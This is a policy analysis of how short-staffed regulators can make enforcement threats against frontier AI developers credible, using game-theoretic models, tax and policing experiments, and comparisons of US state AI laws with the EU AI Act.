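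The same model can describe an enforcer that values deterrence more than a case costs it. Suppose that developers decide one after another whether to break a rule. Each would save 4 by breaking it, and the penalty is 10, so a developer takes the risk only if it puts the chance of a penalty below 40%. If p is the chance that the enforcer is tough and n is the number of developers still to decide, including this one, the developer complies when

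p > 0.4ⁿ

With p at 10%, developers comply as long as at least three decisions remain. If there are five developers, the first three comply and the fourth risks a violation. Frontier developers release new models often, so the series of decisions may be long. It is much shorter for an attorney general who is about to leave office, and who has little use for a reputation that would benefit only a successor.

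A rich developer can build a reputation too. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a chain store faces the same competitor repeatedly, and neither knows how tough the other is. Both may keep fighting at a loss, hoping the other gives up first. X's court challenge to its €120 million fine could make sense for the same reason, even if it is expensive and fails, as long as it makes the European Commission more hesitant next time.

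Reputations for enforcement also fade. Dilmé and Garrett (2015) explain the finding that a publicised success reduces offending only for a while by the cost of moving staff from one kind of case to another, which makes an enforcer that has just acted likely to stay active for some time. Deterrence also depends on what firms know about the enforcer. In the model in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, deterrence can often develop if challengers know only what a defender did last time, but it breaks down if they can find out exactly how the defender decides when to fight. An office that rarely sues may therefore deter more firms by publicising its latest case than by publishing its overall record.

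### Announcing an order

Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, who studied crime policy, found a way for an enforcer that can punish only one offender to deter many. Kleiman summarised the method in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), using an example with two people. The method also works for five developers that each save 4 by breaking a rule, when the penalty is 10 and the enforcer can bring one case a year.

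If the enforcer picks its target at random from the developers that broke the rule, each one's risk depends on how many others did the same:

| Developers breaking the rule | Chance that a given one pays the penalty | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | Comply |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | Comply |
| 3 | 33% | 3.3 | Break the rule |
| 4 | 25% | 2.5 | Break the rule |
| 5 | 20% | 2 | Break the rule |

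With the same staff and the same law, an enforcer could face five developers that all break the rule or five that all comply. If all five are breaking it, each expects to lose 2 and save 4, so they all continue. If all five are complying, any developer that breaks the rule alone is certain to lose 10, so they all keep complying.

Now suppose that everyone is breaking the rule and the enforcer announces an order of priority. If the first developer on the list breaks the rule, it will be the target, whatever the others do. It would lose 10 to save 4, so it complies. The second developer can work this out, so it knows that it will be the target if it breaks the rule, and it complies too. The third, fourth and fifth follow for the same reason, and the enforcer brings no cases that year.

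To get the same result with random targets, the enforcer would need the capacity to bring three cases a year, since each developer's expected loss would then be 6 even if all five broke the rule. It might need this capacity only briefly. Kleiman argues that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if it moves a group from general violation to general compliance. After that, one case a year is enough to deter any single developer from breaking the rule while the others comply.

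### Tests in a laboratory and in Lima

The announced order relies on each developer trusting those ahead of it to act rationally. *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022) describes a game that people recruited online played in groups of ten. Each player owed 100 points but could settle for about 90, and the experimenter could collect by force from only one person in the group. When the target was random, 44% settled. Announcing an order raised this by only 6.8 percentage points, which could have been chance. Also letting players see their place in the queue move up as others settled raised settlement by 31.8 points over the random case, to about 76%.

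An enforcer that publishes a priority list of developers and then says nothing more may achieve very little. It also needs to tell developers lower on the list when those above them have complied.

Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang also tested the idea on real taxpayers in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (2024). Jesús María, a fairly wealthy district of Lima, could seize money from about 400 bank accounts a month, far fewer than the number of people behind on their property taxes. The researchers randomly divided 13,432 of these people into two groups. In one, the district followed its usual practice of warning nearly everybody and seizing money later. In the other, it gave the 400 people at the top of a ranking a firm deadline, on average six weeks away. As they paid, others moved up to take their places.

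Over five months the district collected 9.2% more from the second group, or 7.5% more after an adjustment for a few large payments. It seized money 533 times in the second group and 531 times in the first, so the gain came from how it used its threats. The district later adopted a simpler version of the system.

In the Lima experiment, the firm deadline made people much more likely to pay, but telling the next 400 that they had 12 weeks had only a small effect. Very short deadlines can reduce the number of people who pay voluntarily. Kapon and colleagues give the example of a city that can seize money 100 times in 50 days, where 60% of people can find the money within 10 days and the rest within 25. With a 25-day deadline, 200 people pay voluntarily. With a 10-day deadline, only about 140 do, because the city uses up its seizures on people who would have paid a little later. A developer may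 likewise need months to build a new safety test.

The district's formal legal warnings, which it often didn't follow up, also increased payment, by about as much as the firm deadlines did. Copying this would be risky for an AI regulator, because a handful of frontier developers would notice the first empty threat, whereas thousands of taxpayers cannot easily find out what happened to one another. The amount of tax owed was also seldom in dispute, and the district could take it from a bank account without years of litigation.

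### When the order breaks down

An announced order cannot deter breaches that the enforcer doesn't see. In the five-developer example, the developer at the top of the list complies only if its chance of getting caught is above 40%. If the chance is 30%, it expects to lose 3 and save 4, so it breaks the rule. The developers below it expect to lose even less.

Sometimes everyone can see the harm but not who caused it, as might happen if an AI agent broke into a company and left no sign of which developer had built it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) models a defender that suffers an extra loss if it retaliates against the wrong attacker. In this situation, each attacker's choices affect the others'. If one developer is notorious for losing control of its agents, investigators will suspect it first, and the others can be more careless with less risk of being blamed.

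The enforcer's choice of first target is critical if one of the five developers is rich enough to fight regardless of the cost. If that developer is first on the list, it breaks the rule, the enforcer uses its only case on it, and the other four, no longer threatened, break the rule too. If the lawsuit lasts three years, they remain unthreatened for all of that time. If the rich developer is last on the list, the other four comply one after another, and the enforcer still has its case available when the fifth breaks the rule.

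Any developer might also ignore the threat by mistake or out of stubbornness. Suppose each has a 25% chance of doing so, and none can see what the others have done. There is a 42% chance (0.75³) that the enforcer's one case is still available when it reaches the fourth developer on the list. That developer therefore expects to lose 4.2 by breaking the rule, which is just enough to make it comply. The fifth expects to lose only 3.2, so it breaks the rule.

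The last problem is the size of the penalty. An order of priority can make a penalty certain, but that is useless if the penalty is smaller than what the developer saves by breaking the rule. California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year earns in less than an hour. Even if that penalty were certain, it would not persuade such a company to delay a major release by a week. The enforcer would have to threaten something else the company cares about, such as a court order that stops it from offering the model.

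### Random checks and crackdowns

An announced order has a weakness if firms can hide their breaches, because the firms at the bottom know they won't be checked soon. The Cato Institute (2022) summarises economic research, which finds that random audits work better than predictable ones when monitoring is expensive and people can conceal what they do.

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan tested unpredictable checks against drunk driving. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers*, drivers had been able to avoid checkpoints by taking other roads. When an experiment randomised where and how often the police set up checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths by 25%.

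Police sometimes concentrate their checks in short bursts instead. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, showed that this can be the best use of limited resources, and found support for this in Belgian data on speeding. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns* (2004), deals with crackdowns that the police announce in advance.

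Announcing crackdowns can help. Suppose developers comply only if their chance of a penalty is above 40%. If the enforcer has enough inspectors to make it 20% all year round, nobody complies. If it concentrates its inspections in five months of the year, the chance rises to 48% in those months and developers comply until the inspectors leave. That is better than no compliance, although a developer could time a risky release for one of the other seven months.

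An enforcer could choose at random which AI developers' internal tests to inspect, since developers can hide a badly run test. It could then take the breaches it finds to court in an order it had announced in advance.

The enforcer might also get developers to report themselves. *Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants who had caused harm as a group faced smaller penalties if they came forward early, which set off a race to confess. The incentive would be weaker for AI developers with separate incidents, because one developer's confession doesn't expose another's. But smaller penalties for prompt disclosure would still reduce the disadvantage that open companies face when enforcers rely on what companies publish.

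### A ladder of sanctions

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a different way to deter firms with little punishment. An enforcer begins with persuasion, moves to warnings and modest penalties if that fails, and keeps the most severe sanctions for firms that still refuse. It returns to milder measures when a firm reforms. *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (Braithwaite 2018) argues that firms take the initial persuasion seriously because the enforcer has severe sanctions available. The first escalation then works mainly as a signal that the enforcer will keep escalating.

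This saves staff because most cases end early, and it avoids provoking firms unnecessarily. Braithwaite argues from psychological experiments that mild punishment often produces more defiance than compliance, and that compliance outweighs defiance only when punishment becomes severe.

Evidence for the individual steps is mixed. At the American paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied, warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, which counts against a strategy that begins with them. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested a related idea in a laboratory by moving participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether inspectors had found them complying. Participants' behaviour changed less sharply than the theory predicted.

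Gaps in an enforcer's range of penalties also cause trouble. California's DMV could only suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, and it hesitated to do so until a pedestrian had been seriously injured.

Braithwaite sees Kleiman's idea of concentrating enforcement on the next offender as a good way to use the harshest penalties when there are too many offenders to punish. A tax authority that cannot prosecute everyone in an illegal tax shelter can announce that it will prosecute the first person to enter one after a certain date. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, the police told gangs that they could not pursue every crime, but would pursue every offence by every member of the next gang to use a gun. According to Braithwaite, shootings and homicides fell by more than 30%. He also cites research by Braga, Apel and Welsh, which found that the crackdowns deterred the targeted gangs' rivals and allies.

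An analysis of 11 studies of such programmes found a medium-sized average reduction in crime, but only one of the studies was a randomised trial. Hawaii's HOPE programme, which quickly punished drug users on probation for each violation, looked promising at first, but later reviews have ranged from enthusiastic to discouraging. Results from gangs and drug users may also not apply to companies with large legal departments.

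For frontier AI, starting at the bottom of the enforcement ladder may sometimes be a mistake. Talking with the developer is a reasonable response to a late safety report, but not to a model that is already breaking into other companies' systems. Braithwaite prefers to start with dialogue but makes an exception for immediate danger.

### Should the most prominent developer come first?

An enforcer that wins a case against the most famous developer shows the others that wealth won't protect them. Such a case also gets more publicity, and a developer with more users can probably do more harm. But that developer is also likely to have the best lawyers, and if the enforcer lost, the others would conclude that wealth does protect them.

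Kapon and colleagues ranked taxpayers with a formula that takes account of cost as well as size. Adapted to AI, a developer's score would be

(1 − q) × D / (q × k)

where D is the harm that its compliance would prevent, q is the chance that it will defy the threat and k is the staff that a case against it would need. Suppose a prominent developer has D = 10, q = 50% and k = 4, and a smaller one has D = 4, q = 20% and k = 1. The prominent developer scores 2.5 and the smaller one 16, so the enforcer should start with the smaller one. The formula was designed for thousands of taxpayers, however, and leaves out what others would learn from a victory over the industry leader. The enforcer would have to guess all three numbers as well.

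An enforcer that can bring only one case at a time has to leave similar breaches waiting. Starting with the prominent developer is uneven if the enforcer stops there, but if it then works down a published list, it treats developers differently only in timing. Braithwaite describes an approach from Australian tax enforcement that avoids singling out one offender. Officials pursue the ten worst offenders in an industry each year, and a different ten the next year because the first ten have improved.

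Several published rules could decide who comes first:

| First target | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The largest developer | Attracts attention; often the most people at risk | Expensive to sue; penalises size |
| The most serious breach | Easy to justify to the public | Developers may dispute which breach is worse |
| The first breach after a set date | Any developer could be first, so none wants to be | A minor breach might come before a grave one |
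| A random or arbitrary order | Leaves no room for favouritism | Ignores the danger |

Even an arbitrary list may be useful. Auerbach and Fonseca (2020) proposed that courts hear minor contract disputes in an order announced in advance and based on something like the parties' taxpayer numbers. Their laboratory experiment suggested that this could substantially reduce the number of cases. But with only a few AI developers and potentially very serious harm, an enforcer could hardly defend ignoring a dangerous breach because of a company's number.

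A sensible compromise is to pursue the most dangerous breaches first. Among similarly dangerous breaches, the enforcer would start with those that break the clearest rule, then turn to those by developers that have offended before or hid what they did. A developer's fame would not count, though the number of people at risk could count towards the danger. *Channeling Police Discretion* makes a similar case for focused deterrence in policing, as a way to make officers' use of their wide discretion more principled.

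Published criteria would not satisfy everyone. The legal scholar Karen Yeung has objected to Braithwaite's approach because concentrating on one offender can mean pursuing its minor violations before another offender's serious ones. Enforcers also sometimes warn one offender and punish another for the same offence. Mungan (2013) offers an economic rationale for this, but it would probably not persuade a developer that paid a penalty while its rival received a warning.

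California's attorney general has not published an order of priority for AI cases, so when OpenAI complains that his suit singles it out, outsiders have no list to check the complaint against.

### What the AI Office and a state attorney general could do

The EU's AI Office can impose large fines but has a small staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The credible threat that would take the least staff effort is to announce that the first provider to refuse a demand for documents or model access after a certain date will be the office's next case. A refusal is easy to prove and impossible to hide, and the maximum fine is large enough to matter. The office could then choose at random which providers' safety tests to repeat.

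The enforcer should also try to finish cases quickly. A settlement like the one TikTok reached with the Commission over its advertising records frees investigators to pursue the next company, much as a payment in Lima freed the district to threaten another taxpayer. But settlements should not be so generous that developers see no disadvantage in waiting to comply until the enforcer contacts them.

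California's threats are harder to believe because its suit against OpenAI is occupying lawyers whom Attorney General Bonta would need for a case against anyone else, and other developers know it. A quick settlement would free those lawyers for other cases. A longer fight might establish that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, so that later cases would take less work, but until then the threat to other developers is weak.

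In the meantime, Bonta could make a narrower threat by announcing that his next case will be against the first large developer to release a new model without publishing the report that SB 53 requires. Anyone can see whether a developer has published the report, so a violation would be much easier to prove than a breach of an ambiguous safety framework. Because the penalty is so small, he would probably also need to ask for a court order under California's Unfair Competition Law.

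New York and Illinois could add capacity once their own laws take effect in January 2027. If each of the three states can handle one case a year and they divide up the developers, together they can bring three cases, enough to deter all five developers in the example even without an announced order. But if all three states sue OpenAI, the other four developers face no more risk than before.

Announcing a specific threat makes an enforcer more likely to act, but it also makes a failure to act more damaging. Kapon and colleagues used clear priorities and deadlines partly so that people would notice if the district failed to keep its word. An attorney general who says only that AI is a priority can let a breach go without breaking a promise, but not once she has named the conduct and the date. An enforcer with staff for one case should therefore promise only one. Even then, developers may expect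 the next attorney general to drop the policy, unless a statute requires the office to act.

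## Legal devices that bind an enforcer to act

An attorney general who promises to sue the next developer that breaks a rule can still back out. Legislators can try to prevent this by writing a duty to enforce into law, but courts in the US and Europe usually still let enforcers choose not to act.

### Why courts rarely order enforcement

In the early 1980s, prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, to act against states that used drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused and the prisoners sued. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a federal agency's refusal to enforce. It reasoned that an agency must decide whether it is likely to win and whether its staff have more urgent work, and that courts are poorly placed to second-guess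 those decisions. The Court added that an agency generally does not coerce anyone when it declines to act.

US courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, but this presumption does not hold if Congress has set guidelines for when the agency must act. The Supreme Court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it had abdicated its responsibilities. A general withdrawal of enforcement might therefore be easier to challenge than a decision to spare one company.

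Even a statute that says an enforcer "shall" act may not bind it to do so. Colorado law said that police "shall arrest" people who violate restraining orders. Jessica Gonzales repeatedly asked the police to act after her estranged husband took their three daughters, and he killed the girls that night. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the law gave her no personal entitlement to an arrest, citing the long tradition of police discretion.

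*Heckler* covers federal agencies, so it does not bind California's courts. Those courts can order an official to perform a clear legal duty, but not usually to exercise discretion in a particular way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets only the attorney general seek penalties and does not require him to. The Midas Project therefore has little prospect of forcing a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general likewise "may" sue but is not required to.

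In the EU, a company can ask the courts to declare that the European Commission unlawfully failed to act, but only if the Commission owed it a decision. Star Fruit, a Belgian banana trader, lost such a case in 1989 after the Commission declined to pursue France. Complainants have stronger rights in competition law, where the Commission must examine a complaint carefully and give reasons if it rejects it. The complainant can then challenge the rejection in court.

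Under the AI Act, only "downstream providers", companies that build their own systems on a model, have a formal right to complain about the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must identify themselves, so a small company would have to openly accuse a supplier it depends on. A victim like Hugging Face could use this channel only if it had also built a system on the model.

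### What a singled-out firm must show

A company that has been sued can argue that the enforcer spared others who did the same thing, but in the US this defence rarely succeeds. The best place to find evidence for it may be the government's files. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who alleged racial bias could not demand those files until they produced some evidence that prosecutors had spared similar suspects of other races.

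A company without a claim of racial or religious bias can argue that it is a "class of one". It must show that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in the same position and had no rational basis for doing so. Grace Olech won the right to make this argument in 2000, after her village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land to connect her to the water supply but only 15 feet from her neighbours. But in a 2008 case about public employment, the Supreme Court warned that the argument does not suit decisions that depend on discretion. It said that a police officer who stops one of many speeding drivers need not explain why he chose that one.

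To use this defence against California, OpenAI would have to show that Anthropic, Google or Meta had done much the same thing and that Attorney General Bonta had no rational reason to start with OpenAI. Either the scale of the Hugging Face attack or the alleged stonewalling would probably be reason enough.

OpenAI also could not easily complain that its own disclosures had made it a target. In the early 1980s, about 670,000 young American men had not registered for a possible military draft, and the government at first prosecuted only those who reported themselves or whom others reported. David Wayte had written to officials that he would not register. The Supreme Court upheld his prosecution in 1985, ruling that he had not shown the government chose him *because of* his protest. It was not enough that the government knew its policy would catch protesters.

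Retaliation for speech is easier to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated breaches if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. A unanimous Supreme Court let the claim proceed. New York's new AI office will be part of the same department.

A European company has even less to gain from arguing that a competitor was treated more leniently, because EU courts hold that nobody can rely on unlawful treatment that favoured someone else. Enforcers can still avoid the appearance of favouritism by questioning everyone. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on September 1.

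### Independence from ministers

Legislators can protect an enforcer from politicians by making its head hard to dismiss and giving the agency its own income. Congress did both when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis. The president could dismiss the director only for good cause, and the bureau drew its money from the Federal Reserve, not from the annual budget.

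In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the legal protection against dismissal for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. President Trump fired the director in February 2025, and Russell Vought, the new acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. Independent funding had protected the bureau from a hostile Congress, but it didn't stop an acting director from declining the money.

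New York will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of its AI office. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this as an advantage over California's law. The fees should make the office harder to defund, although it reports to a superintendent whom the governor appoints. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are elected, so a governor cannot fire them, but they depend on voters and donors. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, a political body that also negotiates trade with Washington.

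### Deadlines and published reasons

Anyone can petition the federal car safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate a possible defect. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons if it denies it. In 2019 a petitioner asked it to investigate reports of Teslas accelerating without warning. NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021, long after the 120-day deadline, saying the evidence pointed to drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

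NHTSA published its notice months after the deadline, but other carmakers learned from it why the agency had not acted against Tesla, so they had no reason to conclude that it tolerated dangerous accelerators. AI developers could have learned from a similar notice whether Bonta's office accepted OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework. An agency's stated reasons are hard to challenge in court, however. In 1988 a federal appeals court relied on *Heckler* in refusing to review NHTSA's denial of a petition.

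Congress gave complainants more power in election law. If the Federal Election Commission dismisses a complaint or takes no action within 120 days, the complainant can go to court. A judge who finds the dismissal or delay unlawful can give the commission 30 days to comply. If it doesn't, the complainant may sue the alleged offender directly.

A duty to give reasons for not acting is weak if an enforcer can always cite its own discretion. The US Federal Election Commission is an example. It has six seats, no more than three for either party, and needs four votes to proceed, so it often deadlocks. In 2018 and 2021, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that judges could not review a dismissal if the commissioners who blocked the case had relied on prosecutorial discretion. In the 2021 case, a brief mention of discretion at the end of a long legal analysis was enough to prevent review.

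A deadline also needs a sensible rule for what happens when the enforcer misses it. If the Commission misses its deadline for reviewing a merger, the merger goes ahead. Under the same rule, an AI developer would be cleared whenever the enforcer missed the deadline for deciding a complaint against it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how AI Act cases begin and end. The Commission "may" open proceedings that could lead to a fine. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision, after hearing any downstream provider whose complaint started the case. It can reopen a case if the decision rested on misleading information or the company broke binding commitments. But the articles on opening and closing cases set no deadline for either step, and the Commission can avoid a formal closing decision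 by never opening proceedings. Limitation periods do limit how late it can impose a fine.

### Fixed penalties

A penalty schedule sets the amount of each penalty, and a mandatory schedule also requires the enforcer to impose it. Since 2000, California's regional water boards have had to impose a penalty of at least $3,000 for each serious breach of a wastewater permit. A breach is serious if a discharge exceeds its limit by at least 20% for toxic pollutants, or 40% for most others. The boards must also penalize lesser breaches, starting with the fourth within six months.

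An enforcer with a legal duty to act still needs enough staff to carry it out. The boards fell behind, and in 2008 the state had to launch a campaign to clear a backlog of violations that the law had required them to penalise.

Numeric limits make a schedule like this possible, but safety frameworks rarely have any. Whether a developer has filed a document is easy for anyone to check. New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement, and both laws set a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file one. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), New York's office "may" impose this fixed penalty after notice and a hearing, so it can also choose not to. A full year's default would cost a developer only $365,000. The office must also publish a list of developers that have filed, so competitors will be able to see who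 is missing.

### More than one enforcer

If three enforcers each have an independent 30% chance of acting on a breach, the chance that at least one acts is about 66%. But if all three wait for the same evidence or fear the same politician, that chance may be close to 30%.

A second enforcer is most useful when it can overrule the first. Ireland's data protection authority supervises many American technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for telling users too little about how it handled their data. Other countries' authorities objected, and the board on which they all sit ordered Ireland to reconsider. In September 2021, Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million. But agreement took time, and Ireland still decided when to open the case.

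Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, but district attorneys and the city attorneys of the state's largest cities can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which Attorney General Rob Bonta used against OpenAI. These additional enforcers would do little to make enforcement more even if they all pursued OpenAI too.

### Private suits and whistleblowers

The US Clean Water Act lets citizens sue polluters after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already prosecuting the case diligently. In 1992 environmental groups notified Laidlaw, which ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina, that they would sue over its mercury discharges. Laidlaw asked the state to sue it instead, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. Laidlaw and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the notice period ended. A judge found that this was not diligent prosecution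 and let the citizens' suit continue, and Laidlaw eventually faced a penalty of $405,800.

Citizens also cannot sue under this act over violations that were wholly in the past. An AI law with the same limit would do little against a developer that skipped a test before releasing a model, unless the continued sale of the model counted as a continuing violation. A broader right to sue could attract weak suits from competitors or from lawyers seeking settlements. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all leave penalties to public officials. In Illinois, according to the Daily Herald, lawmakers amended the bill to make clear that private citizens could not sue under it.

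SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask for a temporary court order and recover her legal fees. But the law protects only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly.

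A whistleblower's report does not oblige the attorney general to act, but from January 2027 he must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports his office has reviewed. If the summary showed dozens of reports in a year but no cases, legislators would at least have reason to ask why.

### Audits

An independent audit can produce a record of a breach that an enforcer would find awkward to ignore. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before final passage, requires the auditor to describe and explain any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days and send one to the attorney general. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in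 the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also predicts a shortage of qualified auditors, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. The attorney general, like the public, ordinarily gets the redacted report.

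Facebook's experience shows how little an audit can reveal. A privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to hire an outside assessor every two years. In 2017, the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Its assessment covered 2015 to early 2017, a period in which Facebook had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

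California has chosen a voluntary version. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced SB 813, a law that sets standards for independent organisations to assess AI models. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires the attorney general to act on a bad result.

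### Permits

When a company needs a permit to sell a product, official inaction delays the sale. In the US, for example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until it has shown the FDA that the drug is safe and effective, so it has a strong reason to supply evidence and press for a decision. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can release a model without official approval, so inaction favours the developer.

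The Future of Life Institute has proposed licences for advanced AI that would require developers to prove a system is suitable for release. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois look a little like permits, but they require names, addresses and ownership details, not evidence of safety.

Slow decisions can keep useful products from people who need them, and an understaffed agency may leave its work to the applicant. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. The agency approved the aircraft without fully understanding a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. An AI regulator with few technical staff could become equally dependent on developers.

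### Credit for reporting an incident

Suppose a developer discovers its own breach and thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone else will find out. If the full penalty is 10, its expected penalty if it keeps quiet is 2. Reporting makes the penalty certain, so the developer gains by reporting only if the enforcer cuts the penalty below 2, a discount of more than 80%.

Under the EPA's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and normally fixes it within 60 can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. It may still have to pay back whatever it gained from the violation. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that companies have used the policy mostly for minor violations. A serious violation may bring private lawsuits and bad publicity, which no agency can shield the company from.

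Aviation separates the people who collect reports from those who impose penalties. American pilots send accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI version would also have to exclude recklessness, or a developer could run dangerous tests and avoid penalties by reporting them promptly.

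None of the three state laws offers an express discount for self-reporting, although a court could take candour into account when judging severity.

### Automatic triggers for failing banks

During the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover, which made the eventual losses much larger. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories by capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank that falls below the adequate level must submit a recovery plan and limit its growth. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators have 90 days to put it into receivership or document why another course would be better.

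Congress also requires an inspector general to investigate how regulators supervised a failed bank if the failure caused a material loss to the deposit insurance fund.

Compliance improved at first. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) found that banks with low or merely adequate capital raised their capital ratios after the law, without taking more credit risk to compensate. New international capital standards and an economic recovery probably helped too.

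The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test of prompt corrective action. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. Capital ratios tend to fall late, after a bank has made its bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed in 2023.

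Officials can also tamper with the figure that triggers mandatory action. In May 2008 a federal regulator let IndyMac, a large California savings bank, count $18 million from its parent company as if it had arrived by the end of March. The bank kept its well-capitalised rating and avoided restrictions, but failed in July.

An AI law could impose restrictions automatically when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability. But the developer usually runs the test that measures this ability and has a strong incentive to keep the score low, so the regulator would need to repeat the test.

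### The EU's budget rules

Countries that share the euro agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income. If a country persistently exceeded the limit, the European Commission would recommend steps towards a fine, but the Council, made up of national finance ministers, had to approve them. France and Germany were both over the limit when the Commission recommended tougher measures in November 2003. The ministers failed to approve the measures and put the proceedings on hold.

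The Commission took the Council to court. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the Council's decision to suspend the proceedings, because the ministers had not followed the rules. But the court held that their failure to approve the Commission's recommendations was not a decision it could annul, which left the ministers free not to produce a majority.

In 2005 governments loosened the rules to allow more exceptions and longer deadlines. France and Germany still brought their deficits back below 3% of GDP by 2006, helped by economic growth. Compliance elsewhere was mixed. Portugal's deficit reached about 6% in 2005, but its economy was weak. Greece announced in 2004 that it had been over the limit for years, so the leniency towards France and Germany cannot have started its violations. Spain and Finland, which had opposed the reprieve, ran surpluses before the financial crisis.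 The episode weakened the rules, but it did not make every country abandon them.

Reforms in 2011 made penalties more automatic. A proposed fine on a euro country would now take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers voted to stop it. Spain and Portugal became the first real candidates for fines in 2016, but the Commission recommended setting them at zero. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, said that year that France had received extra leeway on its deficit "because it is France".

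The 2011 reform made it harder for ministers to block a penalty, but the Commission could still decline to propose one. A mandatory penalty for AI developers would likewise achieve little if an official could choose never to declare a breach.

### What the AI laws contain

| Device | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
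| Independence from ministers | Elected attorney general | Elected attorney general; AI office under a governor's appointee | Elected attorney general | Independent of national governments, but the AI Office is part of the Commission |
| Deadline to open or close a case | No | No | No | No, but limitation periods for fines |
| Reasons for closing a case | No | No | No | Formal decision, if proceedings have begun |
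| Fixed penalty | No | $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | No |
| Second enforcer | No | AI office, for disclosure statements | Emergency agency, for disclosure statements | No |
| Private suits | Only over retaliation | No | No | No; downstream providers can complain |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Yes, through a separate EU law |
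| Compulsory annual audit | No | No | From 2028 | No; the Commission can evaluate models |
| Permit requiring proof of safety | No | No | No | No |
| Express credit for self-reporting | No | No | No | No |

Illinois comes closest to binding its enforcer, because its audits could expose a breach that the attorney general then ignored. But the audit requirement and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework do not begin until 2028, so in 2027 Illinois will have less to enforce than California or New York.

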